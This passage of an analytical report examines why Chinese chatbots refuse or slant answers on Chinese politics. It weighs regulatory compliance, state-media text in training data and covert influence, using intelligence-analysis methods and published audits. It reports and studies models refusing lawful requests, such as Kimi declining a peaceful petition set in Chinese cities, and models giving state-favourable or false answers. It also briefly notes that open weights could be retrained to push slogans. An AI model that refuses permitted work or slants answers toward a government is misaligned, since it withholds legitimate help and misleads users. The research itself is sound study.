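Evidence from different models can also be dependent. The Japanese models built on Qwen inherited its weights, and Alibaba and DeepSeek train under the same national standard. If ten Chinese models refuse the same question, an analyst who treats the refusals as ten pieces of evidence is mostly counting one standard ten times. ACH does little to prevent this double counting, because splitting one finding that contradicts a hypothesis into three rows of the matrix gives that hypothesis three minus signs instead of one.

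Published accusations have the same weakness. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a European centre on hybrid threats, reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. In 19 of them, the report's own researchers named a culprit. Another 26 cited someone else's accusation, and ten added their own evidence to one. The original accusation often came from a social media company that had not released its technical data, so several reports that agree may all rest on one company's judgment.

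### Does ACH work?

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH and similar techniques long before anyone had tested them properly. RAND, an American research organisation, found that US agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improved their analysis.

The most direct test is *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group had half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then had to use it, while the other had no training and could work as it liked.

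All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, assuming the traits are independent. The largest tribe, the Dengo, had 45% of the population and the Conda had 30%, but the man's combination of traits was about 2.2 times as likely in a Conda as in a Dengo. That made him 46% likely to be a Conda and 31% likely to be a Dengo.

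Training in ACH made almost no difference to the result. Among the trained analysts, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the untrained analysts. But only 12% of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained ones. ACH has no step for considering such starting probabilities, and the training may have drawn attention away from them.

The training did improve some habits. Among the trained analysts, 80% considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 32% of the untrained group, and 60% checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with 4%. But the trained analysts were less consistent. Only 16 of 25 reached a final conclusion that matched their own matrix, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could check reached conclusions consistent with their earlier judgments.

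*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that these analysts gave afterwards. Those who had used ACH gave probabilities that were less coherent, meaning less consistent with the rules of probability, and marginally less accurate. The two papers report the same experiment with 50 people, so they should not count as two independent failures of ACH.

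Earlier studies were smaller. In one with 24 participants, according to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in people without experience in analysis but not in those with it. Several of these studies lacked a proper comparison group or used one whose members already knew ACH.

Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence work differs from the tribe puzzle, whose evidence was complete, true and neatly quantified. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should have done better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, and they see no reason why it would help with real work after failing to help with the puzzle. Their reply is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about the first step of ACH, listing hypotheses, because the puzzle supplied all four and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. The experiment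 therefore could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Someone who has considered only Chinese censorship and Chinese propaganda might gain more from having to write down "data artifact" and "error in the test" than from any scoring rule.

Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, and most added up the evidence on both sides. This makes the experiment a weaker test of ACH as written, but an agency has to work with what its staff do after training. The instruction to ignore supporting evidence is also questionable, since Bayes' rule would use that evidence.

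Others value ACH for making reasoning visible. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that such techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine alternatives. Heuer promised a sound process and a record that colleagues could check, but not correct answers. In the British experiment, conclusions sometimes did not match the matrices. This counts against even Heuer's modest claim, because a matrix is a poor record if the analyst decided on other grounds.

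The evidence supports keeping the list of hypotheses and the row-by-row comparison but dropping the count of minus signs. Britain's Ministry of Defence has partly made this change. Its handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis, then add up the scores. Under Bayes' rule, they would instead multiply the probabilities and include the starting odds.

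### Assumptions, and evidence that someone planted or hid

In the sixth step of ACH, which many analysts also practise separately as a key-assumptions check, analysts look for beliefs that a conclusion depends on but that do not appear in the evidence. An analyst who concludes that compliance explains a model's slant may be assuming that the developer ships the same weights at home and abroad, that the file under test came from the developer, and that the regulator's unpublished tests cover the same subjects as the published standard. If the weights differ, the compliance explanation becomes much less convincing. If the tests cover different subjects, the explanation may still hold, but the published rules become a poor guide to how a compliant model would behave.

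Analysts should list deception as a separate hypothesis. Heuer distinguishes an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. According to Admiral Jeremiah, US agencies had reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons before it did so in 1998. Heuer criticizes them for treating an unproven hypothesis as disproved. Before writing that there is no evidence for a hypothesis, analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true.

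Whether an audit would detect covert influence in an AI model depends on the kind of operation. An audit of a few hundred questions would probably catch a model that recited Party slogans to everyone, but it could easily miss one that slanted its answers only on a rare subject or for a particular kind of user.

This way of thinking can also lead an analyst to err in the other direction, by treating a lack of evidence as a sign of the deceivers' skill, which makes the suspicion impossible to refute. The odds form shows why this is a mistake. A search will almost always find nothing if there is no operation, and will also find nothing if the operation is perfectly hidden, so the likelihood ratio for an empty search is about 1. If the operation is imperfectly hidden, the search might find something, so the ratio is below 1. An empty search can therefore weaken a suspicion or leave it unchanged,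 but cannot strengthen it.

Heuer also suggests noting how easily someone could have concealed or faked each item, and who had a reason to. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer takes a minute to forge. A rival company or another government might have reason to forge a leaked memo in which a Chinese official orders propaganda. A third party could also retrain an open-weight model to repeat slogans and upload it under a misleading name, though an analyst can expose this by comparing the file with the developer's original. China's content rules would be much harder to fake, because more than a thousand services have gone through the filing process.

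### How to word the conclusion

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for how they express uncertainty. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), gives analysts two sets of terms and strongly discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
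| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The standards date from 2007, and ODNI approved the latest revision in June 2023. In the invented example, analysts would call an operation "very unlikely" after the refusal to discuss Tiananmen and "likely" after the discovery of extra slant in the export version. An event with a 44% chance is "unlikely" on the U.S. scale, while the British government uses that word only for 25–35%.

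Confidence is a separate judgment about the basis for the estimate, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Two analysts may both put the chance of an operation at 10%, one by guessing after reading a few audits and the other after seeing the developer's training instructions and its correspondence with the regulator. The first should report low confidence, since a single new document could change the estimate completely.

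An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, an analyst would write that an operation is very unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody outside the company has seen its instructions. The directive also requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and describe possible deception in their sources.

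Even inside the US government, the National Intelligence University (2024) has called for serious thought about refining or replacing confidence levels. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) blurs the distinction between probability and confidence. Its table comparing several scales puts "likely" and "high confidence" side by side, at 60–79 out of 100. A reader of two reports that both use "high confidence" should therefore check whether the phrase describes the probability of the conclusion or the quality of the evidence.

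### How investigators attribute influence operations

ACH and Bayes' rule work on any subject. For influence operations specifically, Pamment and Smith set out a framework in 2022 that sorts evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as website ownership and IP addresses. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, such as when their accounts post and how those accounts amplify one another. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political situation and who benefits.

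A fourth heading, the legal and ethical assessment, concerns whether to blame someone in public, not whether the accusation is true. Investigators may find each kind of evidence in open sources, in a company's private data or in classified intelligence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) draws on the same framework. *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, 2025) reports that the security company Recorded Future and the EU's diplomatic service also draw on it.

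Some of the Russian cases that Smith and colleagues describe contain highly diagnostic evidence. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, investigators found the same content on new websites. They attributed a site to RT only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as a shared IP address and a shared Google Analytics account. Unrelated owners would hardly ever share an analytics account. In another case, the Russian news agency TASS reported a fictitious clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers before the story appeared on the Telegram channel that was supposedly its source, which would rarely happen in honest reporting.

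The evidence in a third case is weaker. The website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, had a cheap Russian registrar, an anonymous owner, a shared server and a free security certificate. Smith and colleagues accept that none of these features proves anything alone but argue that the combination raises confidence. However, the features are not independent, since anyone building a Russian website on a small budget might choose all of them, and most of the evidence comes from the known link to Prigozhin.

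An analyst who has downloaded an open-weight model has a rather different collection of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | In a social media operation | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, IP addresses, payments, shared analytics accounts | The weights and accompanying files, the account that uploaded them and the date. No server logs, payments or messages, and usually no training data |
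| Behavioural | Fake accounts, synchronised posting, disguised sources | Almost none. The developer's choices about releases and marketing are behaviour, but the analyst has to find them elsewhere |
| Contextual | Narratives, language, timing, who benefits | As many answers as the analyst cares to generate, in any language |

The model thus offers more contextual evidence than any other kind. Pamment and Smith consider this the hardest kind to study because interpreting content is subjective. They also warn that asking who benefits can mislead, since operators can make their work look like someone else's. With AI models, the question can also mislead for a simpler reason, because a government can benefit from an effect abroad that it never planned.

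Better evidence would come from the other sources in the framework. The developer holds the annotation rules and the training examples, and the regulator holds its correspondence with the developer. An intelligence service might obtain either. Outside researchers mostly cannot, but they can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which investigators of a social media campaign can't do.

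A more basic limit of the framework is that it presumes an influence operation took place, which is the point in dispute with a slanted model. Pamment and Smith define an influence operation as an organised attempt to achieve an effect on a target audience, and attribution then identifies who was behind it.

The same problem affects the scale of state responsibility that Smith and colleagues adapt from the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey. The scale runs from operations that a state ignores, through those that it encourages, shapes, coordinates or orders, to those that its own staff carry out. The criteria for placing a case on the scale include whether the content reflects state narratives, whether the state benefits, and whether an official paper trail connects the operators to the government. A Chinese chatbot could meet all three even if its developer only obeyed the law, because the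 developer had to file documents with the regulator before launch.

Palmertz warns against over-attribution, which means drawing strong conclusions from weak signals, and thinks confirmation bias is most likely among analysts who already expect foreign interference. Such an analyst could mistake a routine licence application for proof of state direction. Before using the scale, an investigator needs separate evidence that somebody planned to affect readers abroad.

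## Do refusals follow the topics that Chinese rules restrict?

If compliance explains the refusals, they should cluster on the subjects that Chinese rules restrict. Two research teams have tested this, and most of their results fit the prediction. But a model trained on censored text might also do badly on those subjects, so only results that censored text would not produce help distinguish the two explanations.

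### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each a request to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. The topics came from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Pan and Xu drew up the list in June 2023, a month before the Interim Measures came out, so it reflects what the state was already censoring.

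Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the results mostly describe the first generation of Chinese chatbots. The other two, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o, are from 2025. Each model received the questions in random order in 100 separate conversations, although Ernie Bot completed fewer. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

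| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| Five American models | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (OpenAI's models only) |

The overall rates don't show that refusals follow the rules, because Pan and Xu chose most of the questions for being sensitive. The differences between topics are better evidence. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements such as the 1989 protests, then on Uyghurs and Tibetans, protests and civic groups, banned religions, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and freedom of expression. It seldom refused questions about China's leaders and policies or about historical tragedies. The order was similar for the other Chinese models. This roughly matches the rules, since Article 4 bans incitement to subversion and separatism,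 while the later national standard lists China's system and history among the subjects a model must not refuse.

The inaccurate answers have more than one likely cause. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed he was a democracy activist, and reminded the user to obey the law. A developer could well have trained a model to answer this way. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That is unlikely to be an approved answer, and it looks like a guess by a model trained on too little text about him. Pan and Xu accept that sparse training data can produce such errors.

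### Three tests of other explanations

Pan and Xu first compared refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English, where text about Tiananmen is plentiful. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports almost no language gap for DeepSeek. On material from Wikipedia pages about subjects such as the persecution of Uyghurs, DeepSeek refused 31.4% of the time in English and 30.5% in Chinese, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the time.

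These results make it unlikely that Chinese-language text alone is the main cause. They don't rule out an effect from the training data, because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers. But text missing from the training data should produce wrong or vague answers, like the one about the Japanese scientist. A model needs examples to learn to apologise and decline, and developers normally supply those in post-training.

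The second test used 30 less sensitive questions from the list, on subjects including Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, Taiwan, the Great Famine, Hong Kong's national security law and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese models refused these much less often than the full list, and the gap between Chinese and American models was smaller. This result counts against weak engineering, small budgets or the preferences of Chinese customers as the main cause, since those should affect less sensitive questions too.

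The test is less convincing at ruling out training data as the cause. Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics by their own judgment and checked that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The less sensitive topics are therefore also ones the Chinese web covers well, so a model shaped only by that web would do better on them too.

For the third test, Pan and Xu looked at a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect. It refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. The American models changed little over the same period. This is the pattern to expect if the Measures caused the refusals, but the evidence comes from a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less often. Even ChatGLM refused more than three times as often as any American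 model, so something was already restricting it. Older censorship rules are a plausible explanation, because Chinese internet companies could be fined or closed over content long before 2023.

Pan and Xu's study is observational, so they do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. But they cite the internet regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator wrote that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies, including 360, had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. The report came too late to explain BaiChuan's answers in 2023, but it provides direct evidence, which refusals alone cannot, that companies changed their systems under official supervision.

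### What Chinese censors removed before chatbots

The theory of collective action potential predicts more specifically what a Chinese model should refuse. It comes mainly from *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). (Jennifer Pan also co-wrote Pan and Xu.) King, Pan and Roberts wanted to know whether censors mainly remove criticism of the state or posts about events that could bring people together in a crowd. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared.

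They found 87 bursts of online discussion and traced each one to a real event. When the event involved protest, or people known for organising it, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than outside it. During bursts about government policies and other news, the share fell slightly. Censors were no more likely to remove posts that attacked the government than posts that praised it.

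Some of the removed posts had no political content. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about it. On a local site, they also removed all posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner with a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him.

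A government has a reason to treat complaints and crowds differently. Its leaders can learn from complaints which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, but a crowd that someone else has organised may turn against the government.

The 2011 study could have missed posts that software held back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They wrote 1,200 posts, assigned them at random to accounts on 100 Chinese sites and tracked which were censored. Writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference. Posts about a large protest in Hong Kong were not censored noticeably more than posts about ordinary policy, which suggests that the censors worried about crowds on the mainland.

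*Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival to this theory, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The posts are also from 2011 and 2013, and censorship priorities may have changed since.

### Changing one feature of a request at a time

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether chatbots have the same priorities. They first compared countries by giving four Chinese and four American models harmful requests, half of them political, such as help with rigging an election. The gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for the political requests. But randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Averages by country therefore depend a good deal on which models a researcher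 picks.

The main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. An ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful, and the researchers vary three features of the request:

- The place is in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns.
- The citizen wants to mobilise other people, through a petition or a strike for example, or only to write down an opinion.
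- The citizen supports or opposes the government's policy.

One request asks for help organising a protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao in support of the Chinese government's designated protest zones. Another is identical except that it names Lisbon, Porto and the Portuguese government. With 18 policy topics, the combinations produce 216 political requests.

| Type of request | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
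|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| To mobilise others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| To express an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing a request's setting from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Mobilisation raised it by 27 points, and opposition to the government raised it by 15. Two AI reviewers labelled the answers, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found nearly the same gap between China and foreign countries.

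Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers swapped in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. A lack of knowledge can't explain the refusal, because Kimi could have reused most of the Canadian plan. This is the strongest evidence in either study against the refusals being an artifact of the training data. Censored text may have supplied the official phrases in Kimi's reply, but something else taught it to withhold help it could give.

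Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. Mobilisation had about the same effect as in English, 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank to 18 points, partly because the models gave vague or partial help more often in Chinese (23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English). Counting those answers as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points, which is still only half the English figure. This fits poorly with the prediction that a Chinese developer would control Chinese answers most tightly.

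### Why refuse to help the government's supporters?

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests to write an opinion in support of one. Both figures are averages over Chinese, foreign and invented places. For China alone, the refusal rate for pro-government mobilisation must be at least 44%, since the models refused 86% of all requests about China and a quarter of those requests were for pro-government mobilisation.

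General caution about crowds doesn't explain this well, because it would apply everywhere, and the Chinese models helped with most requests set abroad. Liu and colleagues also tested harmless community projects, such as a charity book drive. Asking for help organising one, rather than writing about it, raised refusals by only 8 points. The effect was about 19 points larger for political requests, although with only four models this difference could be chance.

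A developer might also make its models cautious to protect users, because organising a protest in China can land someone in prison. This may explain why the American models refused 23% of requests set in China, mainly the risky ones, and almost none set elsewhere. Their refusal rate was about 22 percentage points higher for requests to mobilise people against the government than for requests to state the same opinion. For mobilisation in support of the government, the increase was 7 points. For the Chinese models, the increases were 24 points for mobilisation against the government and 30 for mobilisation in support of it. Concern for users' safety should not raise refusals more for a rally supporting the government than for one opposing it.

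Simple propaganda explains the results even less well. A chatbot designed to make the Chinese government look popular would help the government's supporters. DeepSeek refused 65 of the 72 requests about China, so it must have refused at least 11 of the 18 that came from citizens who only wanted to write in support of a government policy.

The theory of collective action predicts restrictions even on gatherings that support the government, because censors in 2011 and 2013 removed posts about unofficial gatherings whether the posts supported or opposed it. The security assessment in the Interim Measures also covers services with "the capacity for social mobilization" of any kind. A developer who trained a model with Chinese regulators in mind would therefore have good reason to make it avoid helping people organise, whatever their politics.

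The match is imperfect. The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without mobilising anyone, whereas social media censors in 2011 left much of that kind of criticism up. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have different incentives from the state, because the state learns something from complaints, while a company gains nothing by allowing them and may be punished if it does.

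The models seem able to tell criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the critical opinions as not mobilising anyone. ByteDance's Doubao often refused to classify requests about mobilising people in China. Over-compliance is a natural explanation for refusing requests that a model can recognise as milder. However, a regulator could also count some of this criticism as harm to the nation's image, in which case refusing it would be ordinary compliance.

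### Differences between companies

The compliance explanation also predicts that different companies' models will differ in the details of their answers, whereas a central script would make the answers similar. The four Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues differ considerably.

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of mobilisation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
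| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |

All four models refuse far more often when the request is about China. But DeepSeek refuses opinion requests as readily as mobilisation requests. The theory of collective action therefore fits Doubao and Qwen well, Kimi moderately and DeepSeek not at all, so the 27-point average does not describe Chinese models in general.

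*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, also found differences in style. The group put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, from accounts set to New York. DeepSeek refused most often and most bluntly. The other two gave longer answers, some of them false. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", while Ernie attributed them to "rumours" spread by forces hostile to China. When asked about China's place in the group's press freedom index, DeepSeek responded with an apology that it had not been trained to answer. Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and defended the government, and Ernie called the group a Western political instrument.

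Reporters Without Borders considers these differences slight, and they are slight for a reader who wants to know about Uyghurs, but they matter more for finding the cause. The three companies faced the same sensitive subjects and apparently made different choices about when to refuse and what to say instead. All three chatbots described China as a "whole-process people's democracy", but that is a public Party slogan, which any company could copy or a model could learn from the news. The closest repetition was within one company's product. When asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave two nearly identical answers that didn't mention her name, which would fit a company rulebook. The group published examples but no counts, so its report is better evidence that answers vary than of how often each kind occurs.

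Other audits also found large differences between models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts in a censorship test, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. DeepSeek-R1, in contrast, censored heavily. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, but Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no clear pattern like this. Some refusals in that audit happened because the model didn't know the politician.

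Measured refusal rates for Alibaba's models range from almost zero in one audit to 71% of requests about China in another. The audits used different versions of the model and different requests, and Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the company's platform as refusals. A single refusal rate for Alibaba or for Chinese AI would therefore mean little.

Chinese social media companies varied in the same way. King and colleagues set up a Chinese social media site in 2013 to see how censorship worked from the inside. The software offered a wide choice of censorship tools, and the supplier's staff advised them on how to satisfy the government. Of the 100 sites in their experiment, 66 reviewed at least some posts before publishing them, and government-run sites did so more than private ones. The authorities let each site choose its method and still got broadly the result they wanted. Giving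 chatbot developers the same choice would produce the differences between chatbots.

The variation between companies is also some evidence against shared training text as the main cause of refusals. Companies that draw on much the same Chinese web should end up with similar gaps unless they select very different text from it, but they can easily write different rules about when a model should refuse.

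### Would an influence operation produce the same refusals?

Whether these results count against a covert influence operation depends on how the operation works. They make one kind less likely, in which a state body has a model specially trained to win over foreigners. Refusing to help someone in Lyon write about pensions in Chengdu would do little for that aim, and refusing to praise Chinese policy would work against it.

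Chinese models help people organise protests in Chicago that they would refuse to help organise in Shenzhen. But they treated foreign countries and invented towns almost alike, so the foreign setting itself made little difference. The American models were even more permissive and refused none of the foreign requests. These results count against the suspicion that the Chinese models are meant to encourage unrest abroad while preventing it at home.

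The differences between companies are evidence against the idea that officials gave them all the same script. They are weaker evidence against an operation that involved only one company, or one that gave companies a goal and let them choose the means, because either could produce the same variety as the licensing system.

Refusals also cannot show whether officials let companies export the domestic model in the hope that it would have an effect abroad, since the model would refuse the same requests either way.

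## How much slant can arise without an order or intent?

Training text is a poor explanation for refusals, but it may be a much better one for fluent answers that favour Beijing. American companies have no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so their models offer a useful comparison. If those models give similar answers, a pro-Beijing answer from a Chinese model is weak evidence that its developer wanted one.

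Waight and colleagues published the most thorough investigation of this in *Nature* in May 2026. Their six studies trace text from the Chinese state into training data and then into the answers of commercial chatbots.

### State text in the training data

For the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for copies of text from state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. The state-coordinated text came from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

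A program split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scored the document's overlap with the state articles, from 0 for none to 1 for identical text. Web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which lower the score, so 0.2 was enough for a match. People who read the matched documents generally suspected copying.

The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Pages about football and the weather matched at about that rate. Among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24% and was highest for plenums of the Party's Central Committee. A model trained on this collection therefore gets a good part of its information about Party plenums from the Party.

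The matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text on other websites but not copies of Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other pages, where someone had reposted or reused the wording. A developer who blocked every Chinese government and newspaper site would therefore still train on most of this text. State outlets are also often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some sue AI companies for using their articles. Engineers who collect whatever is freely available will end up with a lot of state text even if they have no preference for it.

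OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and the same number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often the continuation was a near copy of the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The state phrases were also harder to predict, so the models were not just guessing clichés.

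Messing (2026), a co-author who reran the tests, reports that newer models complete far more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from a change of method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much, and a match anywhere in the answer counted. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within a single model avoids this problem.

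### What 6,400 articles did to Llama 2

A model may memorise a phrase without its answers changing. To measure the effect on answers properly, someone would have to train a large commercial model twice, once with the state text and once without it, which would be enormously expensive. For their third study, Waight and colleagues instead gave extra pre-training to Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta whose original training text contained very little Chinese.

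Researchers trained three versions of an existing model: one on scripted news, one on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics from the same years, and one on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same post-training on ordinary English instructions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

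After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". A version trained on the same number of unscripted articles from state-controlled media answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system. The version trained on random web pages still answered yes.

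The differences between the three versions are the clearest evidence that slant can arise without an order to the developer. All three had the same post-training, so only the added text can explain the differences.

The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. Text that a model processes late in training tends to influence it more, and in this experiment the state articles came after nearly everything else. In a commercial model's training data, they would be scattered among trillions of words. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge not knowing how closely the experiment resembles how companies train their models.

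The added articles had their strongest effect on answers in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They had a smaller effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it, and some effect in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

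In the fourth study, nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to the same question asked in English. Both answers were shown in the same language, so the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

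Waight and colleagues then had AI models judge a larger set of answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The effect evidently does not disappear in more capable models.

When asked in Chinese, several of the models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, as well as China, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Friendly official coverage of China's partners might explain this. A model could also reflect Chinese writers' patriotism without any help from the state, but that is unlikely to explain more favourable answers about North Korea.

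The fifth study repeated the comparison using real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same gap. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. Slanted wording could therefore end up in text under a person's name, with no sign that a chatbot was involved.

The last study looked beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan and Iceland, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, because a government has most influence over a language that few people use elsewhere. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power compared with the English answers. The pattern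 remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same local languages.

By the time the paper appeared, after almost a year and a half in review, the companies had essentially retired the models it covered, as the team explained in Good Authority. Messing therefore repeated the tests on newer models. For those models, the correlation across countries between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

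For China, *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, seven of them American and two from DeepSeek. All nine give more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The update, unlike the original paper, leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so their results cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

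### From slant to intent

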